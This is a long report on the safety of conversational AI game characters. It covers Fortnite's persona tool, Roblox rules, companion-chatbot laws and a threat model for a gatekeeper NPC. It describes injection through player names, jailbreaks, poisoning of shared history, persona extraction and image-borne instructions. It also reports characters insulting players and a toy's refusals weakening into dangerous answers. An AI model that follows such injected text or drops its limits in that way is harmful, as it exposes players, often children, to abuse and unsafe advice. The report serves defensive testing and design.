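In Epic's sample code, the model outputs how many times it has spoken to the player and how it feels about the conversation. It makes sense to get the feeling from the model, because it exists only in the conversation. The count is better kept in code, which can track it exactly, because the model has only a condensed history to work from and a player can tell it a different number. This does no harm in a demonstration, but if a creator copies the pattern to award a prize after ten visits, the prize could be awarded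 at the wrong time.

The password lock that Epic Games suggests is harder to build safely, because players speak and the code has no typed word to compare. The creator could make the lock safer by giving the model a list of 20 possible passwords and having it identify which one the player said, while storing which one is correct only in the code. A player might get the character to recite all 20, so the code should also limit the number of guesses.

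Text is the riskiest of the five kinds because the model can put anything in it. A creator can show it on a billboard or in a pop-up message, so it needs the same moderation as speech. The software hides this text when code prints it to a log, which makes it harder for a creator to collect what players have told a character.

### Rule 1.22 and the locked characters

Epic introduced Rule 1.22 for these characters on the day it released the tool. The rule applies all of Fortnite's existing developer rules to personas, prompts and character designs, and adds three prohibitions. Creators may not make a persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance (1.22.1) or one that acts as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion (1.22.2). They also may not try to get around Epic's safety systems, for example by designing a persona to bypass content restrictions (1.22.3). Penalties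 go up to an account ban. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists no later change to the rule, though Epic says the log is incomplete.

All three prohibitions concern what the creator does, but much of what goes wrong with a character comes from the player. A grumpy cat that is looking for its owner isn't designed as a romantic partner, but a player can try to narrate it into a love scene, as players did with characters in Where Winds Meet. A player can also ask the cat for medical advice about a rash. The creator hasn't broken a prohibition in either case, so stopping the conversation is up to the model and Epic's filters. Epic gives one specific example of how these work: if a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character directs them to professional help, whatever its persona.

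Epic also forbids creators to mislead players, which rules out characters that falsely claim to record people. For example, a villain may not tell players that he is storing their voices, because the tool can't store them. This is sensible on a platform with many children, who might believe him.

Epic restricts its own characters more firmly. Since 30 July, creators have been unable to edit the voices and personas of 17 of the 36, including Fishstick, Peely and Midas. Creators can still place these characters on their islands, but can't rewrite them as bigots. They also can't use conversations on "brand islands", which they build around other companies' properties, such as Squid Game, so the tool doesn't yet expose those companies to what happened with Vader.

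Locking a persona doesn't stop players from trying to talk Fishstick into saying something foul. It also prevents creators from correcting Epic's mistakes. When publishing opened, Epic Games listed a fault in the locked character Red Ruin Joni, who introduced herself as "Helsie Midnight". Creators could not fix it, and Epic planned the repair for 20 August, three weeks later. That delay is acceptable for a wrong name, but a more serious fault would require a hotfix from Epic, and a cautious creator would have to remove the character from the island in the meantime.

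The characters also speak only English. This excludes many players but makes moderation easier, because Epic's filters have to check replies in only one language.

### When strangers write the persona

Epic wrote Vader's instructions and could test that one character before release. It can't do the same for every creator's character. It could check the persona that a creator submits, but the game's code may add to it during play, players supply the rest of the conversation, and the model can answer the same words differently each time.

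Human reviewers have missed much simpler problems. Before the conversations feature existed, PC Invasion found that 13 islands in a database of approved Fortnite games had the name of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in their titles. Judging a character takes much longer than reading a title, because the reviewer has to talk to it, perhaps for an hour. Since August, creators have also been able to connect coding agents such as Claude Code directly to the editor, according to Epic Games' *42.00 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*. One person can now build islands faster, so reviewers may have more of them to check.

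Most of the bad personas will probably come from carelessness. One of Epic's examples is a fierce barista who wants to shut down a competitor. A creator who makes her contemptuous of everyone recreates the problem Vader had with adopted children and Spanish speakers, but doesn't break rule 1.22.3, because the creator didn't intend to bypass anything. Islands can also sell items for V-Bucks, and since December 2025 Epic has had a specific rule for messages that directly urge players to buy. A creator can apply that rule to a written advertisement, but a talkative shopkeeper persona might urge a child to buy something even though the creator never wrote such a line.

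A hostile creator has far more control than a hostile player, who has only a microphone. The creator writes the character's beliefs, decides when it speaks and can change its instructions once the player has relaxed. The person harmed may have done nothing except enter an island that looked like a coffee shop. But the creator also leaves better evidence, because Epic can read the persona and the code without listening to any player. Once Epic has found one malicious persona, it can search for similar wording elsewhere. That should make rule 1.22.3 easier to enforce against creators than a similar rule would be against players, whose words Epic mostly doesn't keep.

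Epic's shared layers protect islands whose creators haven't thought about safety, but a mistake in those layers affects everyone. Wert, in *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player*, reported the "unknown user" replies that the live filter blocked. Someone who appears to work for Epic answered that the shared rules seemed to be steering characters to address players by their outfits too often. So the model had been following Epic's instructions, which Wert could not change, over Wert's own.

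Another creator reported in *[Persona] FN 40.30 completely broke instructions in Personality* that a character stopped following its personality prompt after a platform update. Epic marked the problem as fixed. One complaint can't show how many characters the update affected. But if an update makes characters ignore their creators' instructions, they may ignore safety instructions too, and a creator who tested a character before the update won't know. It would be worth retesting published characters after every platform update, even if nothing on the island has changed.

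Sharing one model also lets Epic repair every island at once. If each creator ran a separate model, a trick that worked on one might fail on the next, but a fault found on 500 islands would need 500 repairs, some by creators who had stopped maintaining their games.

### Roblox and the adults-only label

Under the rules in *Games with Generative AI*, Roblox moderates everything that goes into and comes out of its own AI tools. Creators may use another company's model instead, but they are then responsible for what it produces. Text must still pass through Roblox's chat system, so creators can't use an outside model to avoid the platform's text filter.

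| | Fortnite | Roblox's own tools | Outside tools on Roblox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the replies' safety | Epic runs the filters; creators must follow its rules | Roblox moderates inputs and outputs | The creator, with Roblox's chat filter as well |
| Telling players that it is AI | Built-in icon and interface | A notice at the start and throughout | A notice at the start and throughout |
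| A game whose purpose is endless chat | Rule 1.22 sets no age limit | Adults only | Adults only |
| A character that remembers earlier sessions | The tool clears its memory after each round | Adults only | Adults only |

Roblox instructs its own model to produce only content suitable for all ages, even in games with a higher rating, except that it may generate weapons in games rated for at least mild violence. This makes a frightening ghost difficult to create with Roblox's tool, so a creator who wants one has a reason to use an outside model. That model's output must match the game's rating, but the model doesn't receive Roblox's instructions. The characters most likely to need close supervision may therefore run on models that Roblox doesn't control.

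Roblox also promises not to punish users when an acceptable message produces a forbidden reply. This is fair to a child who asks an innocent question. It also protects a tester who deliberately draws out a forbidden reply through a series of individually acceptable messages. But to punish that tester, Roblox would have to guess at intentions, and it would sometimes guess wrong about a child.

Roblox requires a Restricted label, which keeps out users under 18, on games with "extended interaction". This includes games whose main purpose is continuous conversation with an AI character without a time limit, such as a game called "Your AI friend". It also includes any game in which the model can recall a player's earlier sessions, even if each conversation lasts only a few minutes.

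The tests on talking toys, including the GoLabs panda, support this concern with length and memory. But Roblox's first test depends on the game's purpose. A child could talk to a shopkeeper in a fishing game for an hour, and the shopkeeper's limits might weaken just as much as those of a character in "Your AI friend". Limiting the length of each conversation would address that more directly. The memory test may also cover harmless characters, such as one that remembers only the name of a player's dog.

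Fortnite gets a similar result on memory by clearing the session after each round, so it doesn't depend on creators answering a questionnaire truthfully, as Roblox does. Roblox is much stricter about friendship, however. Epic bans romantic and intimate companions, but a persona that is simply a player's best friend doesn't obviously break rule 1.22. Epic leaves that decision to parents, through a single permission that covers AI features across all its products, so a parent can't use it to allow a barista character but refuse a devoted best friend.

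### Finding failures without transcripts

In the four months after 30 July, there appear to have been no public reports of players getting a character on a published island to break its limits. The problems Epic has publicly acknowledged with the tool are ordinary bugs, such as the one involving Joni's name.

This is mildly encouraging, but the first clips of Vader spread because he was already famous. Hardly anyone would be interested in an unknown character swearing on an island with 40 visitors a day, and people are less likely to share a harmful answer if it is polite. Epic also keeps no recordings or transcripts to search, as with Vader, and receives a text log only when a player reports a character. The log may come from the recent conversation, which the model has only while the round lasts. If it does, Epic could not see the words of a bad reply that a child mentioned to a parent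 only after the round ended.

Creators also have little information to work with. In Epic Games' test window, they can click on a reply to see the prompt that triggered it and the earlier messages that influenced it. For live games, Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* describes two new charts, one showing the share of players who talked to a character and the other showing how often those players did so. If players discovered that a character would swear, both numbers might rise, and the creator would think the island was doing well.

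An invented example shows how hard rare failures are to find. Suppose players hold a million conversations a day across 2,000 islands, and one in 100,000 contains a serious failure. That makes ten failures a day, but the average island, with 500 conversations a day, has only one every 200 days, so no single creator would notice a pattern. If one failure in 20 leads to a report, Epic gets a report every two days and can start to see what the failures have in common.

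Keeping transcripts wouldn't necessarily catch more failures than relying on reports. If Epic stored a random 1% of these conversations and read them all, it would read 10,000 a day, many of them with children, and find one failure every ten days. In this example, reports would reveal five times as many failures and expose only the conversations that somebody had complained about.

Reports don't give a representative sample of failures. A player who has worked for 20 minutes to make the barista swear won't report her, and a child who gets dangerous advice in a friendly voice may not know that anything is wrong. Other players can help if the child isn't alone with the character, because everyone in the voice channel normally hears the questions and the answers. Epic Games' *v41.20 Known Issues and Pre-Release Updates* treats it as a bug that muted players couldn't hear them.

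Epic could learn more without keeping conversations. Its filter already examines replies, so Epic could count how many the filter replaces on each island and then discard the text. A sudden rise would point to a new trick, a bad persona or a false positive like Wert's, and creators would benefit from seeing the count too. The count would leave out failures the filter misses. A slower, more thorough model could look for those after the character has spoken, so that players don't wait longer, and keep only a category and the island's name. According to the forum report *[Persona] Processing time for replies too long, players leave*, one tester already waited up to ten seconds for some replies, although Epic couldn't reproduce the delay.

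Epic could also send human or automated testers into published islands and keep the full conversations, because no player's privacy would be affected. If 300 varied conversations with a character produce no failures, its failure rate in conversations of that kind is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. Such testing would expose a careless persona that fails often. A hostile creator could hide the bad instructions behind an event that the testers never trigger, so Epic would also have to read the island's code. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would almost certainly not show up in 300, and Epic would probably learn about it only if a player reported it.

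## Laws and store rules for characters that talk freely

Epic and Roblox set the rules for their own platforms, and since 1 January 2026 a California law has also covered some conversational characters. A game character can be exempt if it cannot discuss certain subjects, but that is hard to guarantee for any character that runs on a general language model.

### California's companion chatbot law

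The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The bill places duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot's platform available to people in California.

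If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it made. It must also warn that these chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

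Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke these rules can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is hard to estimate how much a fault that reached thousands of players would cost the operator.

One of SB 243's three exclusions covers bots "used only for" customer service and similar business purposes. Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens On Many Companies* (2025) that the word "only" could bring a shop assistant under the law if it also meets social needs. Amazon's assistant was unlikely to be covered for writing out a spaghetti recipe, but an assistant that remembered customers and asked how they were coping might be.

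Voice-controlled speakers are also excluded, provided they don't sustain a relationship with the user or give replies likely to stir the user's emotions. Some talking toys would probably not meet these conditions. Miko 3 told testers it would be sad when they left, and the GoLabs panda could resume a conversation a month later.

### What a game character must be unable to discuss

The remaining exclusion is for a bot that is a feature of a video game and is limited to replies about the game. It must be one that "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a dialogue on other subjects unrelated to the game. A single reply about algebra might be acceptable, because one reply is hardly a dialogue. The clause makes no such allowance for the three named subjects, even in a game whose story is about grief or depression.

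Suppose a teenager tells the boatman with the lost bell that she hasn't slept for weeks and feels worthless, and he kindly asks what is wrong. Nobody wrote him for this conversation and the player hasn't tricked him, but he is now discussing mental health. If "cannot" has its usual meaning, he falls outside the exclusion.

The wording of the law supports this reading. The customer-service exclusion depends on what a bot is used for, while the game exclusion, in the next line, depends on what a bot cannot do. Courts often assume that legislators intend a different meaning when they change their wording. The law's purpose also supports this reading, because exempting a character from the crisis procedure makes very little sense if it gets into conversations about self-harm.

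Law firms have also read the clause this way. Bass, Berry & Sims, in a note republished by Mondaq as *Is Your Chatbot Too Friendly*, says the exclusion depends on whether a game character is "capable of" talking about mental health or sex. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) says such a chatbot "must not be able to" discuss them. Neither addresses a character that stays on its subject until a player works hard to move it off topic.

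On the contrary reading, a bot is "limited to" replies about the game if its developer designed it that way, so a player who gets past the limits doesn't turn a merchant character into a companion. The legislature's summaries give this reading some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) simply lists "video game characters" among the excluded products. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the excluded product as a bot that is a feature of a video game, but added "as specified", which refers to the conditions.

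A better argument for this reading is that under the strict one, the exclusion would cover almost no characters. Developers can make a general model very unlikely to discuss a subject, but they can't make it impossible. If one successful jailbreak disqualified a character, the exclusion would protect only characters whose possible replies someone had approved in advance, and those would seldom meet the definition of a companion anyway. A studio's legal position would also change whenever a player found a new jailbreak, perhaps without the studio knowing.

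There appears to be no court ruling or official guidance on the clause. The strict reading fits the words better, but a judge could reasonably apply a less extreme version of it and ask whether ordinary players can easily get the character to discuss the excluded subjects. The boatman who answers the teenager would fail that test, though one who discussed those subjects only after an hour of determined manipulation might pass. Both would pass a pure design test if the studio had written the right instructions, which seems too generous given how often instructions alone have failed.

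A character outside the exclusion still has to meet the definition before the law applies. A gatekeeper who forgets each player when a round ends can hardly sustain a relationship, unless every exchange within the round counts as a separate interaction. Characters in Where Winds Meet come closer to meeting the definition. Their friendship ranks persist, they send gifts every week, and players have led them into a sex scene and a discussion of advertising.

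### Why the exclusion will matter more in 2027

In September 2026 California passed a stricter law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so it keeps the same ambiguous exclusion for games.

For an operator that allows children, the new default settings switch off lasting memory and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must assess the risks to children before release and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion. If the law covered a game character, that character could hardly tell a child it was afraid. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

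California's new child safety law for companion chatbots takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, so California appears to have left a six-month gap between the end of those duties and the start of most of the new protections.

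Courts may strike down some of the speech rules. In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the law, cites Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court rejected the argument that interactivity made games legally different from books. That precedent looks more useful against a ban on "excessive praise" than against a duty to refer a suicidal child to a helpline.

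### Three other states

Washington's HB 2225 uses the same "cannot discuss" test as California's law. Oregon's SB 1546 defines the systems it covers more narrowly. According to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a system counts only if it is designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It must do all three, so a game merchant who remembers a player but never asks about their feelings would be outside the law even without its exclusion for games.

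Oregon's exclusion is also worded differently, covering game software that "does not respond to input" on subjects such as mental health and self-harm. A studio can test whether its software responds more easily than it can prove that the software is unable to. But read literally, even "speak to someone you trust" is a response. Epic's characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help, and it would be perverse if the safest reply made a character lose its exclusion. A studio could avoid the problem in either state by having ordinary code pause the character and display the crisis information.

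New York went much further. Its earlier companion law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. The governor signed another law in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI that people address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts some customer-service bots that can't respond on other topics, but it has no exemption for games.

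The law bars operators from giving minors certain features, including replies suggesting that the system is a real or fictional character who is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". A gatekeeper who complains of sore feet suggests this, and a merchant who calls the player an old friend implies a personal relationship. The text therefore covers ordinary role-playing, though the legislators probably had companion apps in mind. Operators may offer such features only to users they have verified are not minors, and until the state's rules on age checks take effect, a player's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

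| Law | Applies from | How a game character can avoid its duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Stay limited to the game and be unable to discuss the named subjects |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Meet much the same test |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Lack one of the companion behaviours, or not respond on the named subjects |
| New York's 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | No game exclusion; avoid the listed features or check ages |
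| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Be obviously AI to all players |

### The European duty to say that it is AI

The European Union focuses instead on whether players know what they are talking to. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of its AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people are informed that they are dealing with AI. A later amendment delayed some related duties, but EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* describes a grace period only for marking generated content, which ended on 2 December.

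A provider does not have to tell users that they are interacting with AI when this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an NPC in a single-player game, provided the game makes clear that no other person can take part and the character is obviously AI to all users, including vulnerable ones. According to Covington, the draft had mentioned NPCs in video games generally. The narrower final version is sensible, because a child in a multiplayer game with voice chat could easily mistake a character for another player.

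Where the duty applies, one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as systems that talk with children. A line in the terms of service does not meet the duty. The character must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, so a gatekeeper in a multiplayer game can't insist that he is human. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will rely on them. Lejman's *Same NPC, Different Rules* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

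The duty in Article 50(1) does not change if a player talks the gatekeeper into discussing politics. It is therefore much easier to test than California's exclusion, but it does not keep a character on its subject. A separate article of the Act bans some harmful manipulation, and Lejman reports that the Commission's examples include AI characters designed to push players towards spending more.

### Valve's rules for games on Steam

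A studio that sells its game through Steam, Valve's online store for PC games, must also follow the store's rules. Valve's *Content Survey*, which developers complete before release, separates material made with AI during development from "live-generated" content, which AI tools create while the game runs. An NPC's unscripted replies are live-generated. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reports that Valve later revised the survey to make clear that the company isn't interested in behind-the-scenes efficiency tools, but kept this distinction.

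For live-generated content, the developer must tell Valve what guardrails will ensure that the AI doesn't generate illegal content. As with every Steam game, the developer must also keep the promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches its marketing. In the survey, Valve sets no minimum standard for the guardrails and doesn't ask for a failure rate. Vader's swearing and Barn Rat's free gift would not be illegal, so a developer could fully answer the question about guardrails without mentioning either risk.

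Valve does not currently accept games with adults-only sexual content generated live, saying that such content could undermine its efforts to enforce legal limits and meet customers' expectations. The rule seems to be meant for games that offer this content, and it is unclear how Valve would treat a game whose players persuade an ordinary character, such as an innkeeper, to produce it. Valve's reviewers can inspect every picture in a build, but they can't check a character's replies in advance because the model writes them during play.

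Players can report a game for legal violations or other problems, and Valve's staff assess the reports. Roberts noted in *Steam AI policy updated* that Valve had also introduced a system for reporting illegal content in games with live-generated AI. To correct the survey after approval, a developer must contact Steam Support, summarise the change and explain how a tester can reach the content. A studio that replaces the model on its own server should therefore check whether its description of the guardrails is still true, even if the game that players download hasn't changed.

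### What a developer would need to document

The records that Adam's Law requires are a useful template for proving that a character stays on its subject, since none of these rules sets out a method. An operator must describe how it evaluated each kind of harm and what it did to reduce the risk. Larger operators will also need an outside auditor to report on the tests of those measures.

A studio would start by writing down what the character's subject covers and what lies outside it, including hard cases. If the boatman's brother drowned, the writers need to decide how he may talk about grief. The studio should then keep a dated copy of everything that shapes his replies, such as the model version, persona, filters and any memory that lasts between sessions, so that people can tell which version a test result describes.

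The tests should cover each excluded subject separately, in ordinary talk and in long or deliberately manipulative conversations, and the record should give the number of attempts as well as the failures. As with the 300 test conversations on a Fortnite island, finding no failures in n independent conversations only sets an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Three thousand conversations without a failure therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a game with a million similar conversations daily. A studio can use such a result to argue that ordinary players will rarely move the boatman off his subject, but not that he "cannot" discuss something.

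After release, the studio should record player reports, the number of replies the filter blocked and the date of each fix. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or persona. For Europe, it also needs either a written assessment of why it is obvious to the actual audience that the character is artificial, or a copy of the notice players see.

These records could hurt the studio in court. A log showing that testers got the boatman to discuss self-harm is good evidence that he can, which may be enough to lose the exclusion under the strict reading of SB 243. Not testing would be worse, because players would find the fault and the studio would have no evidence that it had tried to prevent it. SB 243's basic duties are light enough that a studio with a talkative character could simply meet them. From July 2027, though, a character that falls under Adam's Law will also need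 age checks, time limits and restricted memory for children, and a studio may then prefer to give the boatman fewer things to talk about.

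## What the cases share: a map of one character's attack surface

The studio has less to test if the boatman has fewer things to talk about, but it still has to find where his limits could fail. The products covered so far failed in quite different places.

| Case | Who speaks to it | What the model can change | Limit that failed | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Any member of a squad | Mainly what he says | Written ban on offensive words, and the filter behind it | Insults that bystanders heard and clips spread | Hotfix within half an hour, by Epic's account |
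| Where Winds Meet | One player at a time | Friendship and small gifts | Apparently no check that the errand was done | Slightly unfair rewards | None announced |
| Adrian Gale, the kidnapping suspect | One player | How much of the plot the player knows | Persona that contained the whole truth | A spoiled mystery | Code that releases facts in stages |
| RyzaChat | One player | Her speech and the player's inventory | Persona, and checks for unsuitable words | Damage to an established character | A warning, then planned limits on subjects |
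| Kumma, the teddy bear | A child, or anyone holding its button | Only what it says | Model's own refusals, which weakened in long conversations | Dangerous or sexual answers | A week off sale, then changed software |
| Amazon's Rufus | Any visitor to the shop | Only what it says | Limits meant to keep it on shopping | A small computing bill | None reported |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer | What the customer believes the fare rules are | No check against the airline's policy | A passenger out of pocket | Damages ordered by a tribunal |

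Most of these limits depended on the model following written instructions. Where gifts or refunds were at stake, nobody seems to have built a check. In several products, one lapse made the next more likely. Epic, FoloToy and Air Canada all seem to have learned of their problems from people outside the company, so any testing they did before release had missed them.

The harm had very little to do with how clever the user was. Inventive players in Where Winds Meet gained small gifts, while an Air Canada passenger lost money after asking an ordinary question about fares.

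Another difference is whether the correct answer is on record. A player's level and an airline's fare rules are recorded, but someone has to judge whether a sneer about Pride Month is acceptable, and people will disagree.

### Everything that reaches the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper in Epic Games' example has two conditions, a certain level and a convincing plea, and ordinary code can check only the level. Wccftech's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* describes a simpler character, a guard players could persuade to let them into a restricted area.

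Epic doesn't specify the details, so suppose that the required level is 20, the gate leads to a tournament with a prize, and a second character guards the yard behind the gate.

| | Part of the system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Words spoken at the gate | The player |
| | Other voices in the channel | Other players, and anyone near their microphones |
| | Player's name and outfit | The player, within the platform's rules |
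| | Player's level | The game, through the creator's code |
| | Persona, and descriptions of the values the model may return | The creator |
| | Shared safety instructions, and the model itself | Epic |
| Stores | Conversation history | Everyone who talks to a character in the channel |
| | Pinned facts | The creator's code |
| | Game state, including who may enter | The game and the creator's code |
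| | Text log of a reported conversation | Epic |
| Outputs | Spoken reply | The model, then Epic's filter |
| | "Worthy" value, yes or no | The model |
| | The gate | The creator's code |
| | Entries in the yard guard's history | Epic's software, automatically |

The player's name is easy to overlook. In the forum post *[Persona] FN 40.30 completely broke instructions in Personality*, a creator had told a character never to mention the player's name or skin, which suggests that the model may receive those details. If it does, a player can send text to the model just by choosing a name, and that text stays there while someone else is talking.

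The history is a little safer than the shared channel suggests. Epic Games states that the software records only conversation directly to or from a character, so two players plotting beside the gate shouldn't add to it. But when the software condenses the history, the summary can omit who said what. "The player claims that the king sent her" might become "The king sent her", and the gatekeeper's model would then treat her claim as fact.

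### Where a player's words gain authority

The software first combines the player's words with the creator's instructions when it builds the model's input. Nothing can fully separate them at that point, so the later points matter more.

The pinned facts are one of these. Suppose the creator wants the gatekeeper to remember each visitor after the history has been cleared, and has the model write a one-line summary of the visitor's case. If the code pins that summary, the visitor's unverified claims become permanent facts. The code should pin only what it has checked, such as "this visitor has reached level 20".

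Another part of the attack surface is the point where the game receives the model's verdict as a structured output. The output in Epic Games' sample code doesn't identify a player. If a level 25 player argued well enough to open the gate, a level 3 friend standing next to her could walk through too.

The code should therefore admit a particular player and check that player's level at the gate. Epic's tools also have a function that detaches one player from a character. A creator could use it to let the gatekeeper talk only to whoever is standing on a mat in front of him, which would make it clearer which player had persuaded him.

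Timing causes a smaller problem, as it did with the boatman's thanks. Epic Games describes a structured output as "fire-and-forget", returned alongside the reply, so the gatekeeper may say the gate is open just as the code keeps it shut. The creator could instead have him say that a clerk must check the register.

### Eleven paths to test

In the next table, low severity means a nuisance, or a loss for the player who caused it. Medium means other players lose something the creator can restore, such as a place in the tournament. High means someone hears something that no correction can undo.

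| Path | Possible failure | Severity | Check | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's words to spoken reply | A slur or sexual remark that the whole channel hears | High | Filter the finished reply before the voice speaks it | Hold long spoken conversations, friendly and hostile |
| Distressed player to spoken reply | He tells a child who feels worthless that they are unworthy | High | Look for distress separately; pause him and show a help message | Mention distress, plainly and indirectly, during a plea |
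| Harmless reply to filter | A stock refusal replaces it | Low | Written lines that invite another try | Make ordinary pleas about battles and weapons |
| Player's words to "worthy" value | A player invents the king's approval and gets a yes | Low | Still require the level; limit attempts | Repeat the same weak plea many times |
| "Worthy" value to gate | A level 3 player enters | Medium | Read the entering player's level from the game | Force a yes for a level 19 player |
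| Shared channel to gate | One player persuades him and another walks in | Medium | Admit one identified player | Send a qualified and an unqualified player together |
| Player's name to model | A name that reads as an order changes his reply to someone else | Medium, or high if the reply is abusive | Call everyone "the visitor" | Join under names that resemble instructions |
| Shared history to yard guard | The guard repeats a lie told at the gate | Low | Separate channels | Lie to one character, then question the other |
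| Persona to spoken reply | He recites his instructions | Low, if they contain no secret | Keep secrets in code | Compare his replies with the persona's text |
| Epic's update to every reply | He ignores his persona | Up to high | Compare results before and after | Repeat a fixed set of conversations |
| Heavy use to model's servers | He stops answering and nobody can enter | Medium | A scripted gatekeeper | Disconnect the model during a conversation |

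A programmer can test the gate without the model by sending the code a yes for players at levels 19, 20 and 21 and seeing who gets in. Until somebody edits the code, a dozen tests like this are enough to establish whether the gate works, but no number of conversations can establish everything the gatekeeper might say.

The distressed player needs particular care because this character's job is to judge whether people are worthy. A child who says they aren't good enough for anything may be trying to get past him or may mean it, and if they mean it, a stern refusal that suits the character would be cruel. The creator can reduce this danger without giving anything up by having the character judge what players have done instead of their worth. For example, he could ask about three arena victories and tell anyone without them to come back later.

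### What the security catalogues add

A creator can compare this map with published lists of risks to check for gaps. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and over 20 case studies.

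| Failure at the gate | OWASP category, 2026 | Closest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| A player's name gives the model an order | Prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| A player gets him to say something obscene | Prompt injection | LLM Jailbreak |
| The model's yes opens the gate unchecked | Excessive agency | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The yard guard picks up a planted lie | Prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
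| He recites his persona | Hidden context exposure | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| Someone keeps him talking to run up the bill | Unbounded consumption | Denial of AI service |
| He gives the wrong entry level | Misinformation | None that fits well |
| He humiliates a distressed child | None that fits well | None that fits well |

Both catalogues cover the attacks fairly well. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) includes separate techniques for discovering an agent's tools and the events that trigger it, which a player could use to work out how the gatekeeper decides. The security company Zenity, which helped write the ATLAS entries for AI agents, describes context poisoning as manipulating the text an agent's model uses to influence its replies or actions. The shared history is a natural place to plant such text.

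OWASP's categories are more useful here than its ranking. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases count for the rest. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first, although the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injections, so fewer successful ones reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. The databases are also unlikely to include incidents such as a Darth Vader character swearing.

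OWASP's main advice is to build the surrounding system so that, when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks". This is right for the gate, but it works less well for a voice character's speech, because the speech is itself important. A gatekeeper that insults a child does harm even if the gate stays shut.

### What Microsoft's testers learned

Microsoft has a red team that attacks the company's own products to find their faults. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods. The team records each case as a system, an actor, the techniques used, the weakness that made them work, and the impact. The paper advises testers to choose the impact first and then work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. At the gate, a tester might begin with "a level 3 player wins the prize" and find that the easiest way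 in is to follow a friend.

The actor in this scheme can be innocent, so it suits toys and games better than a catalogue of attacks does. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is "probably worse" than the same reply to an attacker. They also tested how a chatbot treated users in distress, but oddly filed the test under "Defense Evasion", a label for getting past protections, though the imagined user wasn't trying to get past anything.

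In one of their cases, a model that read both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. Refusals learned for one kind of input may therefore not carry over to another, so the creator should test the gatekeeper by voice as well as in Epic's typed test window.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft want an attack to take much more effort than its reward is worth to the attacker. That makes sense against a thief, but it suits games less well, because a player may enjoy spending a whole evening trying to make the gatekeeper swear. Making the puzzle harder can make it more attractive. Length limits and attempt limits still help, because they restrict what players can do whether or not they are having fun.

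Games also need a different standard of truth, because a general rule against false statements would spoil much of the fiction. A gatekeeper may be playing his role when he warns of a dragon that doesn't exist, but he misleads the player if he wrongly says that level 15 is enough to enter. The creator should list the few facts that the character must get right, such as prices, levels and opening times, and supply them from code.

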